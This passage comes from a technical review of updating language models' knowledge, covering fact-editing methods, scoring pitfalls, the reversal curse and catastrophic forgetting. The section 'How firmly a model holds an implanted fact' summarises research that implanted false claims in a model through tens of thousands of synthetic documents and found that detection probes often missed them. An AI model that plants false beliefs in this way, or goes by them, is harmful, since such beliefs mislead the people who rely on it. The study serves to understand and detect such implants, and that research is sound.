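If the fraction is 0.05, that subject receives 5% of the change. C⁻¹ keeps the fraction small for typical keys by making the edit respond mainly to directions that are rare in ordinary text. Of all the changes to W that give v\*, this edit disturbs the stored pairs least, measured by squared error. The edit has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, but ROME calculates it directly instead of training it.

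### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Applied to one fact after another, ROME began to degrade GPT-J at 32 edits. MEMIT, the method behind the 10,000 edits in 7.4 hours, calculates one change for the whole batch:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts side by side, R contains the gaps between their new and current values, and C₀ is C multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect old facts. The formula minimizes the total squared error on old and new pairs, so it fits each new fact closely but not exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, so that no single matrix changes much.

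AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024), adds a stricter form of protection. Suppose keys had three numbers and all the keys worth protecting lay in one flat plane. A change that responded only to the direction at right angles to that plane would leave all of them alone. AlphaEdit computes a matrix P that keeps only such directions, and uses ΔP in place of Δ. If K₀ contains the protected keys, PK₀ = 0, so

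(W + ΔP) K₀ = WK₀

AlphaEdit computes K₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. These facts leave few directions completely unused, so AlphaEdit also allows edits along directions they hardly use. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only what the sample represents.

Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests. The success test checks whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, the paraphrase test checks whether it still does when the prompt is reworded, and the locality (or specificity) test checks whether answers about other subjects stay the same. The ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a dataset for these tests with 21,919 statements, which are false so that a model can't have learned them already. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and locality requires the true answer to stay more probable than the new one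 for similar subjects. A ruined model that favors either answer at random would score about 50% on all three tests.

| Model and method | Edits | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 1 | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 1 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one at a time | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
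| MEMIT, all at once | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 0 | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT, batches of 100 | 2,000 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, batches of 100 | 2,000 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

ROME is close to ideal for editing a single fact. Fine-tuning also produced the new answer, but the model then gave that answer for many similar subjects too. AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT over 20 batches of edits. Llama 3 kept its scores on general language tests through 3,000 edits, but locality, which measures whether unrelated facts stay unchanged, fell by more than 20 points.

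### Consequences of an edited fact

A new president also changes the answers to questions about the president's party, home state and spouse. RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits by Cohen and colleagues (2023), tests whether models update such related answers after an edit. For example, if an edit gives a person a new father, the model should also name the father's other children as siblings. The editing methods often failed to update the related answers, and putting the new fact in the prompt did better.

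ROME's design makes this unsurprising. The edit responds to the key for "United States", and a question that begins with the new president's name produces a different key, so the edit has little effect on it. The ROME paper acknowledges that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Wang and colleagues list a fourth test, portability, for whether an edited fact carries over to reasoning and related facts. They also describe experiments where editing the definition of a concept had little influence on answers about examples of it. Facts learned by fine-tuning can have similar problems.

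### Collapse after many edits

News keeps arriving, so a developer would have to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested repeated editing by writing CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, the score on neighboring facts declined steadily. ROME's new edits kept succeeding until the model suddenly collapsed, so a developer who checked only the latest edit would have had no warning. A single edit could also destabilize the model, and ROME was more vulnerable to this than MEMIT.

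*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to growth in the edited weights. If an editor ignores its earlier edits, the upper limit on this growth is proportional to the number of edits, t. If it protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the limit is proportional to 1 + ln t. After 10,000 edits, the limit is 10,000 times its value after one edit in the first case and about 10 times in the second. Both limits assume that the gap between the value each edit aims for and the model's current value stays bounded. Once the edits start to distort the model, that gap can grow, and the model can then collapse even if the editor protects earlier edits.

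In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores after 2,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, however, success on Llama 3 8B had fallen to 49%, no better than chance. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and it had also become worse at separating requests it should refuse from those it should answer. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, probably because those two models' layers are built differently.

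Some of these results are hard to interpret. GPT-J's success rate fell to 48% at 5,000 edits and rose to 98% at 10,000, which Suresh and Hariharan say could be an artifact of the test. They also found that models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when the probability scores still looked excellent. They couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

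### Lower success in realistic tests

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that probability scores can hide bad answers. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering tests, and used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Each edit started from the original model. After editing, Llama 2 7B answered only 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work. ROME reached 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and a simple form of fine-tuning 61.1%.

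The questions were only slightly harder, and most of the difference came from how researchers had scored the answers. Many earlier tests used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer as it goes. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets "Horacio" wrong, the test supplies "Horacio" anyway before scoring "Coppola". The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B write its own answer and decide when to stop, ROME's success fell from 95% with the cutoff to 48% without it. One edited model correctly began its answer about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

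Results were much worse after 1,000 edits in a row. Average success across methods and models was 9.3%, and neither ROME nor MEMIT exceeded 0.2% on any model. Simple fine-tuning had the highest success rate, at 40.5%, but the models it produced answered between 0.4% and 20% of unrelated questions correctly. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, though no method reached 30% on Llama 3 8B at any batch size. The study didn't include AlphaEdit.

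CounterFact's facts are also invented, which makes it a weak test of how editors cope with real news. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of more than 500,000 question-answer pairs drawn from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and designed to keep growing as Wikidata changes. Thede, Roth and colleagues used it to compare editors with retrieval and continued fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues cite the study for the finding that editors that ignore their earlier edits typically degrade after a few hundred edits, about a thousandth of the benchmark's length.

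### Methods for longer sequences

Developers can avoid accumulating edits by keeping the original weights and a list of all edits, then recalculating the whole batch whenever the list changes. Liu and colleagues derive an update that gives the same result without a full recalculation. It keeps a running total of the keys so far and measures each new gap against the original weights. The results match exactly for a single layer, or for several layers edited independently. With this method, the upper limit on weight growth no longer rises with the number of edits.

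In a test of 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, made one at a time, the method largely prevented collapse but didn't make each edit precise. The model's MMLU score was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. On CounterFact, success was still 91.3% after all the edits, but the model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of paraphrases, and locality was 8.8%. Both were already low after 1,000 edits, at 54.4% and 11.3%. (This scoring requires the new answer to be the most probable of all, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.) On zsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, paraphrase success was much better, at 84.5%, and locality was 37.2%.

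Other new methods also extend the number of edits a model can take:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protect the directions in each matrix that matter most for general ability, and test up to 20,000 edits.
- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies two editors that use a running normalization, also over 20,000 edits. Early edits made later ones more stable, and removing the normalization caused immediate collapse.
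- *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) replays earlier edits and steers new ones away from their directions. It reports better results on reworded questions after about 5,000 edits.
- Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, edit small groups of neurons, and report that models keep their general knowledge and mathematics scores after 3,000 edits.

Making several edits to the same subject remains difficult because the edits have to share nearly the same key. RoSE, a method designed for this case, outperformed competing methods on Llama 3.1 8B for up to 20 edits in a row, but its performance dropped at 40, according to *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026). A change of government could easily require that many edits to the facts about one country.

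Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, avoid accumulating weight changes by keeping new facts outside the model. Their method, LightEdit, retrieves the relevant fact, adds it to the question and lowers the probability of the model's old answer during generation. They report better results than existing editors, but LightEdit is closer to retrieval than to weight editing.

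### Where editing is still a sensible choice

ROME was meant as a tool for studying how models store facts, and it remains useful for that. Instead of editing a deployed model, developers can add a sentence to its system prompt, which is how Anthropic told Claude Opus 5 about its suspended models. For a handful of facts, this is simpler than editing and usually safer.

Editing makes more sense when the developer doesn't control the prompt. Suppose a laboratory publishes an open-weight model and then learns that the model gives an outdated number for a poison hotline. Thousands of people may run the model with their own prompts, and the next version is months away. The fact has one clear subject, and few other answers depend on it. The laboratory could edit the original weights to fix the number, along with any other urgent errors, and publish the result. Before publishing, it should have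 the edited model write full answers to reworded and related questions, because a probability score could miss a wrong number at the end of an answer.

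## Do trained-in facts become usable, or only repeatable?

A model only has to repeat some facts correctly when asked, such as a poison hotline number, but it has to apply most knowledge to questions that don't mention it. For example, if a nurse asks whether a 43-year-old patient is due for a scan, the model has to apply the new starting age of 40.

Advocates of training say that a model can combine facts in its weights with everything else it has learned. Hou and colleagues argue that retrieval can't offer this, because retrieved facts stay outside the model. Critics reply that training mostly teaches a model to repeat the training text, and that the model reasons better about facts in its prompt than about facts in its weights.

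### The reversal curse

The critics' best-known evidence comes from *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 versions of each sentence, all beginning with the name for some celebrities and with the description for others.

After training on sentences that began with a person's description, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. Given the same people's names, it produced the description 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first in training, the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Larger models and more data didn't help, and neither did training on other people in both orders. Yet a model can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt.

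Next-token prediction explains much of this. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the loss doesn't train the model to produce A after B.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals.

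The reversal curse limits what a model learns from a given text, so one remedy is to add the reverse order to the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way. Rewriting methods such as EntiGraph and Active Reading can also produce sentences in both orders.

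### Stored facts that a question can't reach

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what each model had read. Each biography gave six facts, including the person's birth date, university and employer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

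A model trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, correctly predicted the first token of a fact in the biographies more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, even after training on each biography hundreds of times. Accuracy on the questions was 96.6% when the training data included five versions of each biography, with different wording and shuffled sentences.

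To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from the model's internal values at a chosen word. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe could barely predict the employer until the word just before it. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding facts, as in "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those facts. In the model trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, probes could predict all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

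Writing several biographies for some people also improved answers about people with only one, so a developer may not have to write several versions of every document. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. This fits Han and colleagues' advice to train on documents and questions together.

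In Part 3.2 of the series, also from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could reason with facts they recalled almost perfectly. One task was to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After 10,000 training examples, the model was right about 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another task, each university subject had an arbitrary "luckiness" score, and the model had to say which of two people had studied the luckier subject. After 50,000 examples, accuracy was 53.9%, barely better than guessing. When the model first wrote down both subjects, accuracy was 99.6%.

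These results suggest a remedy that current models often use, which is to write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that writes "screening starts at 40" can easily work out that a patient of 43 is due, but it still has to recall the right fact without a reminder.

### Reinforcement learning with the answer inserted

Hou and colleagues' method, GRIN, trains models to do this. They tested it on BLANK, a set of 776 encyclopedia pages with facts that Qwen3-4B hadn't learned, and COUNTER, the 252 altered pages described earlier, which contradict what the model had learned.

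Each set has three types of questions. Suppose a page says that a Canadian marine biologist was born in 1962 and became director of an institute in 2008. A single-fact question asks for her nationality, a multi-fact question asks for her nationality and profession, and an inference question asks how old she was when she became director.

GRIN first has the model turn each sentence into questions and answers, then uses supervised fine-tuning to train it to reproduce those answers. Next, GRIN gives the model a whole page and has it write more varied questions, with a correct answer to each. Finally, GRIN trains the model on these new questions with reinforcement learning.

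Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times without the page. A program gives attempt i a reward R_i and then computes its advantage:

A_i = (R_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This works in mathematics, where a model that usually fails may still succeed once in eight tries. But if the model has never learned where the biologist comes from, all eight attempts may be wrong and get the same reward. Each reward then equals the average, so there is no better answer to reinforce.

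GRIN inserts the correct answer as a ninth attempt and leaves out the division. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If all eight of the model's attempts are wrong, the average is 1/9, so the inserted answer has an advantage of 8/9 and each wrong one has −1/9. Once four attempts are right, the inserted answer's advantage falls to 4/9. When all eight are right, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops. (The actual reward also gives points for format and for wording close to the correct answer.)

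Earlier methods also inserted correct answers, but they multiplied the training effect by a ratio that GRIN drops: the probability the model gives the answer, divided by the probability the answer's writer gave it. If those are 0.001 and 0.9, the effect shrinks to about a thousandth, so the facts the model knows least get the weakest training.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-4B, except in the last column, which shows how often the old answer came up at least once in five tries on COUNTER's single-fact questions. Self-Tuning is the best of the supervised methods that Hou and colleagues compared with GRIN, and LUFFY is one of the earlier methods that use the ratio.

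| Method | BLANK: single | BLANK: multi | BLANK: inference | COUNTER: single | COUNTER: multi | COUNTER: inference | Old answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 89.9 |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 35.1 | 8.3 | 30.5 | 38.1 |
| GRIN's questions, supervised training only | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 36.4 | 0.9 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 23.0 | 3.7 | 15.8 | 24.9 |
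| LUFFY | 35.2 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 34.7 | 25.7 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 54.6 | 34.4 | 42.4 | 24.1 |
| Retrieval | 69.5 | 11.3 | 39.3 | 70.8 | 7.3 | 37.7 | 8.9 |
| Page in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 84.1 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 2.5 |

On BLANK, Self-Tuning and GRIN recall about the same share of single facts, but GRIN gets more than four times as many inference questions right. If an inference takes two facts and the Self-Tuning model recalls each 54.5% of the time, independently, a rough estimate is that it has both 30% of the time. It gets only 7.1% of inference questions right, so it apparently holds many facts it can't combine. GRIN gets 31.7% right, slightly above the 28% the same calculation gives for it.

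The critics therefore seem right about supervised training on BLANK, though a better method seems able to fix the problem, as the advocates argue. On COUNTER, the supervised methods stopped improving after about 15 passes. GRIN also trains the model to recall relevant facts before it answers, but this recall step alone doesn't explain the gain, since supervised training on the same material reached only 9.3%.

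GRIN's inference score on BLANK is also close to the 36.6% that Qwen3-4B gets with the page in its prompt. Most of the scores are consistent with a test of 183 inference questions, so the difference would be about nine answers. But Qwen3-4B makes poor use of the pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, scored 95.2% with the same pages.

A weakness of BLANK is that Gemini scored 34.4% on its inference questions without any page, more than GRIN did after training. Gemini may have already learned some of the facts, because BLANK leaves out only those Qwen had learned, and some answers may be easy to guess. COUNTER is a cleaner test because its facts are invented, and Gemini scored 2.2% there without the page. Self-Tuning did nearly as well on COUNTER's inference questions as on its single facts, so the sharp drop on BLANK may not be typical of supervised training. Self-Tuning still scored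 poorly on multi-fact questions in both sets.

GRIN's lead was also much smaller on another model, Llama 3.2 3B. On COUNTER, GRIN scored 38.0% on inference questions, compared with 33.8% for Self-Tuning, and 11.0% on multi-fact questions, compared with 8.3%.

Models still gave some old answers after every kind of training. Even a model trained with GRIN gave the old answer about ten times as often as a model with the page in its prompt. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave the old answer almost as rarely as the GRIN model, but got only 23% of the single facts right. A low rate of old answers can therefore mean that the model has lost the old answer without learning the new one.

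*RING* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, on the theory that storing facts in weights is easier than finding them again. It keeps the original weights, adds a second set for the new documents, and trains a router to choose between the two at each token.

### When the question doesn't mention the fact

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, tested whether models apply an update without a reminder. They invented 1,000 changes to facts about real people, companies and other subjects, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about each change. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these articles mixed with real news.

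Li and Goyal wrote 60 indirect questions about invented changes, using only changes that the models had already identified correctly in multiple-choice tests. In one change, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up private sponsorship. A direct question would be about the festival, whereas the indirect one was about which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors. A trained model wrongly listed the festival.

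The trained models' answers reflected the old fact 78% to 85% of the time and the new one at most 3% of the time. This may be the strongest evidence for the critics, but retrieval also did poorly. The question didn't name the festival, so the search often missed the right article, and answers with retrieval reflected the new fact only 17% of the time. When Li and Goyal supplied the right article, that figure rose to 70%, but the old fact still appeared in 26% of the answers.

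The paper's own training method puts some of the model's existing knowledge about a subject before each article, so that the model learns the new fact in connection with the old one. Before answering a question, the model again writes out what it recalls. On a multiple-choice test that included the old fact as an option, Llama's accuracy was 45.1% with this method, compared with 17.3% with ordinary training and the same recall step. The method made almost no difference on the indirect questions.

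Li and Goyal also found that the models predicted the articles equally well whether or not they could answer the questions about them. This supports the earlier doubt about TiC-LM, whose main measure was loss.

However, this experiment trained the models lightly, with one pass over the articles at a learning rate of 0.00001. Lin and colleagues needed a rate thirty times higher for a large collection, and five articles is far fewer than the hundreds of statements a fact may need. The results show the effect of training a model on a few news stories about each change, which is a realistic but hard case.

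### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a model write 40,000 varied supporting documents, added 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained a separate LoRA adapter on the mixture. They compared the results with AlphaEdit and with persuasive system prompts.

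The trained model used the claim in other tasks as well as repeating it. It used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The claim also affected its estimates of bakeries' maintenance budgets, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Training on varied documents carried over to such tasks better than training on paraphrases. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact but failed to produce a consistent set of beliefs.

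Prompting also worked on these tasks, but less reliably when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models to ignore what they had been taught and answer from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models mostly kept it and some tried to persuade their opponent. In a similar test on Qwen3-32B, having the model reason for longer before answering made little difference.

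The plausibility of an implanted fact mattered a great deal. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still point out the error when asked to criticize a text about it. Probes trained on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. These misses are encouraging for updates, since most real news is plausible. But the model already found many of the post-cutoff events believable before training, so they are an easy test.

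Slocum and colleagues' results conflict with Li and Goyal's less than they seem to, because the experiments differed greatly in scale. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for a single claim and a 70-billion-parameter model, while Li and Goyal used five articles for each of 1,000 changes and much smaller models. Trained-in facts can evidently become usable, but it isn't clear whether a developer can afford this for thousands of facts at once, since 1,000 facts would take 40 million documents at Slocum and colleagues' rate. A fact trained in this thoroughly may also be harder to replace when it changes again.

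### New facts and invented answers

Training on new facts can also make a model hallucinate, or invent answers, when asked other questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question 170 times and labeled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

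The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its other answers got worse as it did. When all the training examples were unknown, accuracy on separate test questions was 37.5% at the best stopping point but 25.8% after 50 passes. On the facts that the model had originally known best, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

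K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell on questions of a different type, though by less. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. Interference between facts is another possible explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts. This resembles the behavior of the adapter that answered "Alençon" thousands of times.

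Later work confirms the basic effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on facts the model already knew, but that were not in the training set, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models make overconfident guesses about unfamiliar people, and that training has to undo these before the model can learn the new facts. Meanwhile, the model loses old knowledge, and replay only partly prevents this.

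Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early, removing the unknown examples, or replacing their answers with "I don't know". These remedies are of little use for updating a model because all three work by not teaching it the new facts. However, Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and trained it on bare questions and answers. Lin and colleagues trained on varied documents mixed with plenty of ordinary text, and their model learned many obscure facts while keeping its general ability.

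### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Most of these studies don't separate cases where the model can't recall a fact from cases where it recalls the fact but can't use it. A decisive test would. Researchers could take a large open-weight model and several thousand real-world changes from after its training cutoff, half of which replace an old answer. They would randomly assign each change 5, 50, 500 or 5,000 varied texts, then train some copies of the model by supervised fine-tuning and others by a method like GRIN.

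To test whether a model can use trained-in facts, researchers would first ask it for each fact directly. They would then ask reversed, inference and indirect questions, and count only those for which the model had recalled every fact it needed. Li and Goyal came closest to this by choosing changes that their models could already identify, but they had only 60 indirect questions.

The test also needs a comparison with facts that the model learned in pre-training and recalls equally well. GPT-4's trouble with celebrities' parents suggests that models can't always use those facts either. If the model used the new facts as well as the older ones, the advocates would be right that training can add ordinary, usable knowledge. If it still used the new facts much less well after training on 5,000 texts for each, the critics would be right, and a developer would do better to put the page in the prompt.

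## How much does an update damage what the model already knew?

Even when training makes a new fact usable, it can make the model lose something it knew before. In TiC-LM, monthly updates did almost no harm when half of the training data was replayed from older data, but Atreya and colleagues' model lost half of its arithmetic score after training on new Wikipedia text alone.

### Why new examples disturb old answers

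Take a tiny model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose output for the inputs x₁ and x₂ is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 1. In the old task, the input (1, 1) should give 2, which the model already outputs. In the new task, the input (1, 0) should give 3, but the model outputs 1. The table shows the effect of training the model only on the new task, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.25.

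| Step | w₁ | w₂ | New task (should be 3) | Old task (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| End | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Both tasks use w₁, so correcting the new answer makes the old one wrong. The model could get both right with weights of 3 and −1, but training doesn't find them because the update contains no example that tests the old answer. If the developer adds the old example, as replay does, training ends at 3 and −1.

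Suppose instead that the new task is for (1, −1) to give 4. Training on this alone also takes the weights to 3 and −1. They move further than in the table (a distance of 2.8 instead of 2), yet the old answer ends up unchanged, so a larger change in the weights can do less harm.

Each weight in a language model helps with many tasks, so an update can damage what the model already knew. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that mixes an old behavior with a new one. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone, if run to the end, reduces the old behavior's share to zero, even though the model could represent both. If 25% of the training data is replayed examples of the old behavior, that behavior ends with a 25% share. Real updates stop long before that point, and researchers disagree about why some do more damage than others.

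### How much the weights change

One view is that a smaller or simpler change to the weights does less damage. LoRA offers a way to test this because it allows only low-rank changes. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics. They found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter.

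The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 256, which is unusually high. The new skill is either writing short Python programs or solving grade-school word problems, and each new-skill score is the method's best. The older tests cover common sense and school science and were run at or near the end of training. All scores are percentages.

| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | Older tests, full | Older tests, LoRA |
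|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens of code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics questions with answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA protected old abilities well when the model learned from code, though the model also learned less. But with programming questions and answers, the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. In mathematics, LoRA gave almost no protection. The web pages caused the least forgetting, and Biderman and colleagues point out that they consist largely of ordinary English sentences, so they may have worked partly as replay.

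Later work has qualified both findings, that LoRA learns less and that it forgets less. The Thinking Machines Lab experiments described earlier showed that a well-configured adapter can learn as much as full fine-tuning on small datasets. Some of LoRA's protection against forgetting also came from the choice of learning rate. Biderman and colleagues trained each method at the rate where it learned best, but *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning forgets less at a lower rate. In its tests, which included GPT-2, a small model from 2019, some fully fine-tuned version always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but that it forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates.

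In the most relevant test of adding knowledge, LoRA didn't preserve old knowledge any better than full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a set of medical exam questions. With full fine-tuning, the model learned 191 new answers and lost 264 old ones. With LoRA, it learned 193 and lost 286. The LoRA adapters were on the attention matrices only, which Thinking Machines Lab found to be a poor choice, but a hospital still shouldn't count on low rank to protect what its model already knows.

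### How far the outputs move

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed a different explanation, based on the model's outputs instead of its weights. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and software tools, some with reinforcement learning and some with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised scores on the new task while scores on six older tests barely moved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only when scores on the older tests fell.

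To find out why, they turned to a much smaller network that they could train to completion. It had learned to recognize pictures of clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, with any even digit counting as a correct label for an even number. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothes. The best predictor of forgetting was the average, over inputs x from the new task, of

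D_KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

π₀ and π are the output probabilities of the original and updated models. A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% in the small network. Developers can also measure the distance during training without any old data.

An example shows why reinforcement learning keeps the distance small. Shown a handwritten 4, suppose the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.2 and "7" 0.2. Both even answers are correct. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the network itself and strengthens the correct ones, so it tends to remove "7" and leave the rest in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence of these new probabilities from the old ones is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A supervised dataset might label every such picture "8",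 which is just as correct but gives a divergence of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. (This is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well.)

Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on how far training moves a model from its existing outputs than on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing outputs, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They also found that a language model given supervised fine-tuning on a reinforcement-trained model's answers matched that model on both old and new tasks.

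On-policy training uses the model's own current outputs. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed that it reduces forgetting in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also greatly reduced forgetting with less computation by having the model write new training answers only at the start of each pass through the data, though generating the answers just once, before training, wasn't enough. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a consistent result. Training on worked answers from a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own answers were presumably more similar to the large model's.

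There is some evidence against the rule in *RL's Razor*. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen2.5-3B trained with reinforcement learning kept more old ability than a supervised version, although its outputs had moved further. It also kept 68% of the attention components that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised version. But they measured the distance on the old tasks, whereas the rule concerns distance on the new one. They also tested only one model, and started the reinforcement learning from the supervised version.

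A larger problem, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge, is that nobody knows why a shift on the new task should damage unrelated knowledge. Their account is also less helpful for facts than for skills. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, some of them close to what the model would write anyway. But if a model gives the new screening age a probability of 0.001, an updated model that always gives the correct age must diverge from the original by at least 6.9 nats.

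### Whether updates fit together

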